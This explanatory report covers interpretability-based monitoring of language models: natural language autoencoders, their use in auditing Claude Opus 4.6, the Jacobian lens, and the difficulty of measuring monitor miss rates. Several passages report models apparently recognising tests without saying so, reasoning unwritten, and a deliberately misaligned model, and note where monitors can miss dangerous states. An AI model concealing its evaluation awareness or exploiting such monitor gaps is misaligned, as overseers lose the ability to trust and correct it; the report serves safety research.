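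### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, without a fixed list of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation x from a middle or late layer, scaled to length one. It takes the place of one token in a fixed prompt, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about it.
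2. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads those paragraphs and produces an estimate x̂ of the original activation. It never sees x.
3. Training lowers the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

The verbaliser produces nonsense if both copies start untrained for these jobs. The researchers therefore first took activations from the ends of text snippets and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each snippet. They trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations after this stage, and 60% to 80% after full training.

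The squared error does not require the explanations to be readable or true. The initial summaries and a penalty for drifting too far in style keep them readable, but making them true is harder. They sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the input text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even then, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on neighbouring tokens.

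Their best example of practical use comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations repeatedly described the user's first language as Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still switched languages when the researchers replaced it with champagne. The explanations led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The explanations only had to suggest a cause, because the researchers could confirm it in the training data.

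The audit also found cases where Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. No one can check such a reading directly, but the researchers found that these readings were more common on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less common after the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. This supports the measure on average but doesn't show how often a single reading is wrong.

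In another test, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Agents given these explanations succeeded more often than agents given other tools, even without access to the data that caused the misalignment.

A verbaliser's text explanations avoid one consequence of absorption. A reader can infer dishonesty from an explanation that mentions forgery, even though a general latent for dishonesty may be zero. An automatic search for the word "dishonesty" would still miss it. The training objective also gives the verbaliser little penalty for omitting a dangerous state that accounts for only 0.1% of the variance, since the omission adds at most about 0.1% of the variance to the error.

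Scoring interpretability readings requires a further judgement. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 used an investigator with interpretability tools and a judge that scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the state to a concrete choice by the model. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% is also not an error rate, since the true share is unknown.

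### The December 2026 update

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, so reading its output may reveal less of its reasoning.

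Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement is more credible because Anthropic has no commercial reason to be so cautious about its own tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn toward practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

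Researchers are developing translation tools that need less compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) improved Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map to read concepts from a layer, so it doesn't need a second language model to write paragraphs. The new version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they present it as preliminary research, not as a monitor.

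### What adoption can show

Production use shows that a monitor's computing needs and false alarms are tolerable, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor catches what it should. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. A developer might reasonably choose a somewhat less accurate probe because it needs about a twenty-thousandth of the computation.

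False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because a user may complain when a harmless request fails but will not complain about getting forbidden help. To estimate the miss rate on live traffic, a developer would have to search the exchanges that raised no alarm. If one in 100,000 of these is harmful, a random sample would need about 30 million exchanges to contain 300 harmful ones.

A cascade makes this worse, because the second classifier never examines exchanges that the probe scores low. Anthropic could send the second classifier a random sample of the 94.5% of traffic that the probe does not escalate. This would reveal some of the probe's misses, but not those that the second classifier also misses.

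Outsiders have even less information. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), published the day before Lindsey's update, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood.
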